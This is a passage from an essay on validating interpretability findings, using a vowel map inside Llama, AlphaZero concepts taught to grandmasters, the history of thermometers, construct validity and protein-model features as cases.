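This means that the angle at K between the lines to P and Q is more than 90 degrees, or equivalently that K lies inside the sphere with diameter PQ. The midpoint of PQ is half a diameter from both P and Q, so any vowel inside the sphere is closer to the midpoint than they are. A vowel outside the sphere is never the closest at any point on the line from P to Q. If all vowels were equally far apart, every angle would be 60 degrees and no third vowel would ever be the closest.

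On the IPA chart, /i/ is in the top front corner. Both /o/ and /ɛ/ are lower than /i/, and neither is further forward, so the angle between them at /i/ is less than 90 degrees. Stretching the chart vertically or horizontally doesn't change this. The chart therefore rules out /i/ and predicts a central vowel instead, such as the one in "but". A plot of F1 and F2 makes the same prediction, because /i/ is in a corner there too.

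The result for "store" therefore counts against both, but it doesn't clearly support Llama's map either. On that map, the central vowels lie between the back and front ones, so a line from /o/ to /ɛ/ should pass close to them, and they should appear before /i/. A word that has moved only slightly from /o/ should still be far from any front vowel.

The two-dimensional map may simply leave out too much. The push takes place in 2,048 dimensions, so the prediction should use distances in the full space, calculated from the average embedding of the words with each vowel. Another possibility is that /i/ isn't between the two vowels at all. The push also subtracts /o/, and once /o/ is weaker the model may fall back on a common alternative. Three checks could tell these explanations apart:

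- Subtract /o/ without adding another vowel. If /i/ still appears, it is probably a fallback.
- Push words with /o/ towards several different vowels. A fallback would appear for all of them, but an in-between vowel only for some.
- Push words with /ɛ/ towards /o/. Since being in between doesn't depend on the direction of travel, /i/ should appear again, this time near the end.

The choice of starting words also matters. "Store" ends in /r/, and few English vowels occur before /r/, which limits the possible rhymes. Words such as "coat" would make other vowels more likely to appear.

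McLaughlin and colleagues looked for straight lines on their map because they had seen these intermediate vowels, so those vowels can't independently test the map. A proper test would use new pairs. Ten vowels form 45 pairs, and for each the researcher could write down which third vowel the model's distances predict and which the chart predicts. Shuffling the vowel labels would show how many correct predictions to expect by chance. If the model's distances did clearly better than chance, that would show that the arrangement predicts the effects of interventions. The test needs phoneme labels to identify the vowels in the output, but it doesn't require knowing the tongue's position.

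### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

The strongest case of validation without an existing human concept comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from its internal states and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

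They represented each idea as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations. For a given chess position, the program's search compares many possible continuations. The researchers looked for a v with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ are the activations along the best continuation and z⁻ those along a worse one. No human label enters this formula.

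This produced too many candidates, so the researchers filtered them. For each idea, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating that idea. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a control, helped less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the remainder, keeping only directions that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than activations from human games could.

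Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four ideas. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
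| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later justified giving up the queen.

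The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12. But the 13 changes are whole numbers, with eight gains and two losses, so an average of 0.85 implies a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain may still be real, but it is much less certain.

The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for unusual moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to that. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. The control with the earlier version of AlphaZero supports the claim that the ideas themselves are teachable, but the experiment with people can't separate those ideas from AlphaZero's general style of play.

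An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's own move. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where the program is stronger than any human and games have clear winners, but few other fields have a comparable one. Someone who extracted an unfamiliar idea about vowels from Llama would have no superior expert to check it against, although they could test whether the idea helps people predict Llama's rhymes.

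Schut and colleagues also found the ideas hard to name. They described one roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but warned that such labels oversimplify. To explain another, they measured its links to familiar concepts such as space and recapture. The grandmasters could learn an idea from examples without having a name for it, but the researchers returned to human chess vocabulary to describe it.

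### Does it matter what a finding resembles?

Some researchers would judge a finding by the causes it identifies, not by its resemblance to a human theory. Joshi and colleagues state this position best, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. A developer who wants to make refusals more reliable needs to know which internal changes cause or prevent them, and in which situations. The pattern inside the model doesn't have to look like anything in a psychology textbook. A resemblance can even do harm, because people tend to see human concepts in structures that work differently. On this view, researchers should report exactly what they changed, what effect they measured and which other explanations fit the results.

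Joshi and colleagues add that what researchers can discover depends on what they can do to the system. Two iron filings, one magnetized, look and weigh the same, but bringing a magnet near them reveals the difference. Likewise, if the positive texts in a dataset are all about holidays and the negative ones are all about illness, no analysis of that data alone can separate mood from topic. A researcher has to find or create cases where one changes without the other.

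This account of what should count as evidence that a model uses something is convincing, but it gives less guidance on how to describe what the model uses. "Adding this list of 2,048 numbers changes the next word" may be true, but nobody can apply it to a new situation without knowing what the list stands for. Joshi and colleagues accept that the average effects of interventions do not determine a feature's meaning. The measured effect also needs a description, and the Llama study used "rhymes", which is a human category.

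Causal tests don't always single out one explanation either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often contain several pathways that each produce the same behaviour. In the invented example with two heads, a sufficiency test would give some support to both "head A finds the rhyme" and "head B finds the rhyme". The paper recommends more targeted interventions and, if these still leave several explanations, reporting all of them.

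Choosing a name is therefore part of the science, because different names imply different predictions. Suppose someone finds a direction that turns rhymes for "boot" into rhymes for "beat". They could call it "tongue further forward", "brighter sound" or "spelled with ee", and the English experiment would support all three. In a French model, the first name implies that a similar direction will turn rhymes for "doux", which has the vowel of "boot", into rhymes for "su", because [y] differs from [u] mainly in how far forward the tongue is. The second implies that rhymes for "su" will appear only partway along the direction, before rhymes for "si". The third implies no clear prediction, since French rarely spells these vowels with "ee". Disputed theories are still useful as a source of names to test, even if none of them can be the standard for judging the finding.

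## Weighing the evidence when no standard can be trusted

Physicists once had several kinds of thermometer and no independent way to know the true temperature, so they had to use the instruments themselves to decide which one to trust. A researcher with a probe, an intervention and a disputed vowel chart is in a similar position. Psychologists have the same problem when measuring traits such as intelligence, and have developed their own methods for dealing with it.

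### How physicists chose a thermometer

The philosopher Hasok Chang told the story of the thermometer in a 2004 book, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces many of the original measurements. If three thermometers are marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, with equal degrees in between, they disagree between those points. When the one with mercury reads 50, the one with alcohol reads 44 and the one with water reads 26. Finding out which is right requires knowing how each liquid expands as the temperature rises, but measuring that requires a thermometer that already gives the true temperature.

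Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. On his scale, where water boils at 80, a mixture he calculated to be at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton thought the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied they were cooler. They would again have needed a thermometer they could trust to settle this by measurement.

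In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault took up the easier question of whether thermometers of the same kind agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. The test assumes little more than that a thing has only one temperature at a time, so it doesn't depend on any theory of heat.

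Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct. Two kinds of thermometer could each be consistent and still contradict each other. Agreement between different kinds can also be weak evidence. Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics favoured other methods that gave much lower temperatures. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, concludes that each of those methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement.

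Chang describes the longer history as one of successive correction, or *epistemic iteration*. People first judged instruments by whether they followed the feeling of warm and cold. The instruments proved steadier than the feeling, so people came to believe the instrument when the two differed. They then used crude instruments to check whether water boils at a constant temperature, and used the boiling point to build better instruments. Regnault even put mercury thermometers, which had failed his test, inside his air thermometer to correct for the air in its thin tubes. The tubes held so little air that the mercury thermometers' errors hardly mattered.

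The same approach could improve the map of Llama's vowels. A researcher could start with the existing phoneme labels, use the map to find suspicious ones, correct them and build the map again. If relabelling the diphthongs moved /ɪ/ back to its charted place, that would be some evidence for the correction, but the position of /ɪ/ was the reason for making it. The correction would be more convincing if the new map also predicted the intermediate vowels in the rhyming experiment better than the old one did.

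### Does the vowel map agree with itself?

Regnault's test is easy to apply to Llama. A researcher could divide the words at random into two halves, build a map from each and correlate the distances between vowels on the two maps. Each map uses only half the words, so the correlation understates how reliable a map from all of them would be. If r is the correlation between two maps and each new map uses n times as many words, the expected correlation between the new maps is

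r(n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation of 0.6 between the halves therefore implies 0.75 for maps based on the full number of words. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging interpretability claims, recommends this formula for deciding how many prompts an experiment needs and cites 0.7 as a conventional minimum.

Random halves share the same labels, prompt and fitting procedure. Regnault found the fault in mercury thermometers by changing the glass, which should have made no difference. The equivalent test for the vowel map is to change the pronouncing dictionary or the wording of the prompt.

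The test also applies to the references. In the MRI study by Moran and colleagues, speakers resembled each other much more in their formants than in the shape of their vocal tracts. This shows only which measure is more consistent across speakers. It doesn't support the acoustic reading the way Regnault's results supported air, because the comparison isn't neutral. The study counted two vowels as "the same" if they came from the same word, and people recognize words by ear, so speakers have good reason to keep the sound constant and less reason to keep the tongue constant.

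### When the reference makes mistakes too

Suppose a reference and a model each answer 1,000 yes/no questions, such as whether one vowel is higher than another. The reference gets 90% right and the model 95%. Their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong where the reference is wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference right** | 855 | 45 |
| **Reference wrong** | 95 | 5 |

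Because each question has only two possible answers, the model and the reference also agree when both are wrong, which brings their total agreement to 860 questions, or 86%. The reference is wrong in 95 of the 140 disagreements, about two thirds. Someone who treated the reference as a gold standard would count all 140 as the model's errors and report that the model is 86% accurate.

A second model has copied the reference, so it agrees with the reference on 100% of the questions and is right on 90%. It scores far higher on agreement than the first model, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

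A perfect model would agree with this reference only 90% of the time, so a higher score should make a researcher suspicious. At 97% agreement, the model and the reference differ on 30 of the 1,000 questions. The reference is wrong on 100, so the model must have repeated at least 70 of its mistakes.

With a third source, it is possible to estimate everyone's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. Say a listener answers the same questions and is right on 80%. If all three make independent errors, and are equally likely to err on "yes" and "no" questions, the listener will agree with the reference on 74% and with the model on 77%. Double each agreement rate and subtract 1, which gives 0.72 for the model and the reference, 0.48 for the reference and the listener, and 0.54 for the model and the listener. If a is the reference's accuracy, then

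(2a − 1)² = (0.72 × 0.48) / 0.54 = 0.64

so a is 0.9, which is correct.

The estimate goes badly wrong if the sources aren't independent. If the listener had learned all the answers from the reference, the two would always agree, and the same formula would estimate the reference's accuracy at 100% and the model's at 86%, even if the reference contained many errors.

People and language models can make the same errors even when neither has copied the other. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the human raters took negative words as a sign of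 rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

The vowel map's independence from the chart is doubtful. The probe's labels are written in IPA symbols, and the people who wrote them probably learned the symbols from the chart. Llama's training data may also have included descriptions of the chart. Comparing the map with listeners' similarity judgments or measured formants would avoid at least the link through the labels.

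### What makes a measurement valid?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly. They proposed that a concept gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of predictions about how the concept relates to other concepts and to things people can observe. Researchers validate a measurement by testing those predictions.

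In people, the network around vowel height includes a higher F1 and a longer duration for lower vowels. A text model has no F1 or duration, so it needs a different network. If Llama represents height, it might mistakenly rhyme "bit" with "bet" more often than with "bat", and pushing it from "bit" to "bat" might pass through "bet". If a direction only sorted ten vowels in the expected order, there would be little reason to call it "height".

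When a prediction fails, either the measurement or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, discusses this problem for tests of abilities such as reasoning. Theories of human intelligence predict that reasoning and working memory go together, so a model that scores very high on one and very low on the other casts doubt on either the tests or the theory. Freiesleben would usually doubt the tests first, because the methods for designing them are still immature. It likewise seems right to doubt the labels before phonetics when explaining the odd position of /a/ on Llama's map.

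Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used, rather than of the measurement itself. On their account, researchers have to defend each interpretation or use with an argument. An app developer who uses Llama's phoneme vectors to suggest near rhymes needs evidence that users get good rhymes. A phonetician who wants to use the map as evidence about human speech has to defend far more assumptions. Freiesleben objects that this account gives little help in working out what a concept such as reasoning means.

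In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter account, in which a measurement is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the measurement. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network.

That objection has less force for vowels in Llama, because identifying a word's vowel is a much narrower question than how well a model reasons, and researchers can change the model's internal numbers directly. On Borsboom's account, the map's vertical axis measures height only if differences in something that deserves the name "height" cause differences along the axis. A correlation can exist without that causal link, and nobody has tested for the link in Llama.

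Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, keep the causal requirement but distinguish what a procedure can measure from what it does measure on a particular occasion. In the vowel study, fitting a probe to embeddings may well be able to measure how vowels are arranged, even if split diphthongs spoiled the result for /a/ and /ɪ/. The study would then need better labels rather than a different method.

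### Three properties measured in three ways

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that two measurements can agree because they use the same method, even if they are supposed to measure different things. They proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

Here is an invented example for Llama. A researcher scores 100 pairs of words on how far apart the two words are in vowel height, vowel backness and vowel spelling. The researcher measures each difference in three ways, using a probe on the embeddings, the output of the rhyming head, and an intervention that tests how large a push it takes to turn one word's rhymes into the other's. H, B and S stand for height, backness and spelling. Correlations between two measurements of the same property are in bold.

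| | H probe | B probe | S probe | H head | B head | S head | H push | B push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B probe | 0.28 | | | | | | | |
| S probe | 0.60 | 0.22 | | | | | | |
| H head | **0.50** | 0.08 | 0.48 | | | | | |
| B head | 0.08 | **0.64** | 0.06 | 0.20 | | | | |
| S head | 0.45 | 0.07 | **0.72** | 0.66 | 0.16 | | | |
| H push | **0.30** | 0.05 | 0.16 | **0.28** | 0.05 | 0.18 | | |
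| B push | 0.07 | **0.56** | 0.06 | 0.07 | **0.56** | 0.06 | 0.16 | |
| S push | 0.35 | 0.06 | **0.56** | 0.42 | 0.06 | **0.63** | 0.26 | 0.14 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) uses such a matrix to compare ways of assessing physical strain at work, and lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading it. Each bold correlation should be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different properties, whether those properties were measured by the same method or by different ones.

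Backness passes easily, because its three bold values are 0.64, 0.56 and 0.56, and no backness score correlates above 0.28 with a score for anything else.

The height scores do not pass. The probe's and the head's height scores correlate at 0.50, but each correlates more strongly with the spelling score from the same method (0.60 for the probe and 0.66 for the head). The head's height score also correlates more strongly with the spelling intervention (0.42) than with the height intervention (0.28). With 100 pairs, a gap of that size could be chance, but the correlation with spelling is higher in all three comparisons. Much of what the two height scores share is probably spelling. Holding the probe's spelling score constant lowers their correlation from 0.50 to about 0.30.

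Spelling has high bold values, between 0.56 and 0.72, but it narrowly breaks the rules when compared with height. We would expect this if the height scores partly reflect spelling. Measuring height again with words in which spelling and height conflict would fix the problem.

A matrix can't reveal an error that all the methods share. In this example, the height and backness scores from all three methods would depend on the same phoneme labels. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which proposes the matrix for tests of language models, describes a related problem. If researchers analyse test scores too simply, scores that seem to measure a particular ability may mostly reflect the model's size, because larger models do better on nearly everything.

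Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* counts an intervention and an analysis of the model's fixed weights as independent methods, but it does not count zeroing a component and replacing it with its average as independent, since both remove the component. By this strict standard, it is doubtful that the probe and the analysis of the head's output in the vowel study are independent. They examine different parts of Llama, but the head's input derives partly from the embeddings that the probe reads.

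### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A measurement can be reliable and agree with experts while responding to something other than the concept it is meant to measure. Pita studies this problem in language models that social scientists use to label texts. GPT-4, an older model, was asked to identify comments about authority, one of several "moral foundations" in a theory from psychology. When researchers asked about each foundation separately, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had marked as being about authority. When other researchers showed it all the foundations at once, it applied the authority label so freely that only 13% to 19% of those labels were correct. A measurement that goes from labeling far too few comments to far too many when someone rewords the question is unlikely to be following the theory's definition.

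Pita's remedy, *grain calibration*, breaks the concept into small yes/no questions that matter under the theory. The model has to support each answer with a piece of the text, and an explicit rule combines the answers into a label. When the label is wrong, the researcher can see which answer caused it.

Interpretability researchers could test the claim that a direction encodes vowel height by asking whether the direction orders the front vowels correctly, whether it orders the back vowels correctly, whether moving along it leaves backness unchanged, and whether the order survives when spelling conflicts with sound. If all four answers must be yes, a single failure shows what is wrong with the claim.

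But the questions come from a theory, and specialists disagree about this one. Ladefoged's definition of height as the inverse of F1 allows a researcher to compare "bit" with "bot". Fischer-Jørgensen's definition allows comparisons only within a series, which rules that one out. A direction could therefore pass under one definition and fail under the other. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* assumes the researcher has already settled on a theory. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026), which applies grain calibration to a Portuguese model, acknowledges that passing does not show that the concept is valid in Portuguese.

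*The Five Validity Types*, from the Mechanistic Validity framework, separately assesses whether the concept a researcher has named is coherent, whether the instrument is trustworthy, whether the causal evidence is sound, whether the result generalizes, and whether the researcher's description goes beyond the evidence. It ranks claims from "proposed" to "validated" and states that no published interpretability paper has reached the top rank.

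Keeping these questions apart is sensible, because the vowel study would score quite differently on each. The patching result is good causal evidence for one prompt in one model, while "vowel model" is a vague concept that no stated result could refute. The framework's numerical thresholds deserve less trust. For example, it calls two circuits strongly convergent if they share more than 60% of all the components found in either one. Its main example of success, at 67%, may be hypothetical, since it matches a calculation that Mechanistic Validity elsewhere introduces with the word "suppose". In a subject-verb agreement case that the project reports having observed, two methods found circuits with almost no components in common.

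### Is there one true vowel space to find?

When two methods give different answers, at least one may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. Realists and operationalists disagree about which conclusion to draw.

*Realism* holds that a quantity exists independently of how anyone measures it. If a map from the probe and a map from interventions put /ɪ/ in different places, a realist will want to know which is closer to the truth. *Operationalism*, which the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927, identifies a concept with the operations used to measure it. An operationalist could say that the two methods measure different vowel spaces, so the maps don't contradict each other.

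Both positions have awkward consequences. If every method defines its own concept, then mercury thermometers made of different glass measure different kinds of temperature, and nobody can ever correct an instrument. Bridgman later softened his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Realists have difficulty saying what the true value belongs to. In *Measurement Accuracy Realism*, Teller gives the example of the speed of sound in the Sydney Opera House. The phrase doesn't specify whether the building includes the vestibule or whether the door is open, and sound travels faster in the warmer parts of the room. Teller argues that such a phrase fails to pick out exactly one quantity, without denying that exact quantities may exist in nature.

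"Llama's vowel space" has the same fault. The phrase could refer to the embeddings, the output of head 13 in layer 12, or the running list at some other depth, for particular words in a particular prompt. Early physicists couldn't observe temperature directly, but interpretability researchers have all of Llama's numbers. They can compute the arrangement in each of these cases precisely, but they lack a reason to call one of the many arrangements *the* vowel space.

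If one arrangement predicted the results of the others, it would be reasonable to speak of one vowel space that several methods detect. For example, distances between embeddings might predict which vowels appear during interventions, which rhymes the model gets wrong, and how the head's outputs cluster. If each arrangement predicted only its own measurements, it would be more accurate to name them separately. The Mechanistic Validity framework takes a similar position, which it calls moderate realism, in which circuits are real, the instruments are fallible, and disagreement between methods is something to investigate.

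The choice is harder for human vowels. Tongue position, formants and perceived similarity are all real and measurable, and they correlate without being identical. "Which of them is the true vowel space?" may be a poor question, since each helps answer questions that the others don't. This makes the dispute over how to read the IPA chart somewhat less pressing, but the readings still aren't interchangeable.

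### Judging a simplification by its purpose

A reference can be good even when everyone knows it is false. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* discusses two computer models of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe. One divides the forest into flat squares that pass through four stages, from open ground to mature beech. The other adds tree height, so it can represent storms that blow down the tallest trees. Both are far from true descriptions of a forest, but ecologists learn from them. The second model, for instance, suggests that a forest takes about 100 years to lose all trace of an extreme storm.

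Weisberg's solution is to stop asking whether such a model is true. Scientists should instead test a claim of the form "this model is similar to its target, to this degree, for this purpose", which can be true or false. Leaving out the distinction he draws between properties and mechanisms, similarity is roughly

similarity = shared / (shared + only in the model + only in the target)

where each term adds up the weights of the relevant features. The weights depend on the purpose.

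The vowel chart divides vowels into front and back, orders them by height within each series, and spaces the heights equally. This example assumes that human vowels share the first two features but not the third. A teacher might give the features weights of 4, 3 and 1, so the chart would score 7/8, or 0.88. An engineer who needs accurate spacing for a speech synthesizer might use weights of 1, 1 and 6, and the same chart would score 0.25. The teacher and the engineer can both be right to judge the chart as they do, even if they agree on every fact about vowels.

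A researcher who chooses the weights after seeing the result can make almost any two things look similar. For Llama's map, the purpose also has to be more specific than "understanding the model". One such purpose is predicting rhymes that nobody has tested yet, because tests could show that the predictions are wrong.

Llama's map can resemble the chart, and the chart can resemble human vowels, without the map resembling human vowels, because the two resemblances may involve different features. For example, if the map put /ɪ/ above /e/, it would match the chart but not many speakers' tongue positions and formants. To conclude that Llama's vowels resemble human vowels, a researcher needs to find features that all three share or compare the map directly with measurements of speakers.

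### Can a model correct the human theory?

If the reference makes mistakes, they will cause some of its disagreements with a model. The share they cause depends on how accurate the model is compared with the reference. In the earlier example, the model was right on 95% of the questions, and two thirds of the disagreements were the reference's errors. If the model is right on only 80% and everything else stays the same, that share falls to 31%. Nobody knows the share for Llama's vowels, so checking its disagreements with the chart may not be a good use of a phonetician's time.

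Biology offers a more promising case. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features inside ESM-2, a model trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins, and compared them with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, a protein database. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label well, while at most 46 of the model's individual neurons did. With the model's weights scrambled, no features matched.

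Some mismatches occurred because the labels were too coarse. One feature responded to exactly two positions in a certain type of protein region. Swiss-Prot labels the whole region, which is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall was about 1% by the usual measure, which counts single amino acids. When Simon and Zou counted regions instead, its recall was 100%. A researcher who treated the labels as a gold standard would have discarded a precise feature.

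Other features responded to proteins that lacked the expected label. Simon and Zou proposed that the label had been left out by mistake, and a second database, InterPro, confirmed some of these cases. This corrects the human reference, but only modestly. A database is more likely to lack a correct label than to contain a false one, so missing labels are a good place to look for errors. InterPro also relies heavily on patterns in sequences, as ESM-2 does, so the two could share a mistake. A laboratory experiment on the protein would be a more independent check.

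Biologists agree on what a missing label would mean, but phoneticians disagree about what positions on the vowel chart mean. Hu and colleagues give the right general rule for such cases, which is to treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, since the model may have learned to predict its data in a different way from how the world produced them. Deciding whether those hypotheses are true then requires evidence from outside the model.

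By that rule, Llama's map is not a reason to revise phonetics. Its two oddest positions could be treated as hypotheses about English vowels, but measured formants already contradict both.

A better candidate would be a pattern that appeared in several speech models trained on different recordings. Suppose they all grouped the vowel of "bat" with that of "bot" rather than "beat". This would agree with Wood, who classed the first two together because speakers narrow the throat for both. But both vowels also have a high F1, and the models learned from sound, so they could form this group without information about the throat. A phonetician would have to derive a prediction about people that the formants alone do not imply. For example, if the two vowels share a gesture, speakers who narrow the throat unusually high up for "bot" should also do so for "bat", even after allowing for the shape of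 their throats. New MRI films could test this. The evidence for redrawing the chart would then come from the speakers and remain valid even if someone later found a mistake in the analysis of the models.
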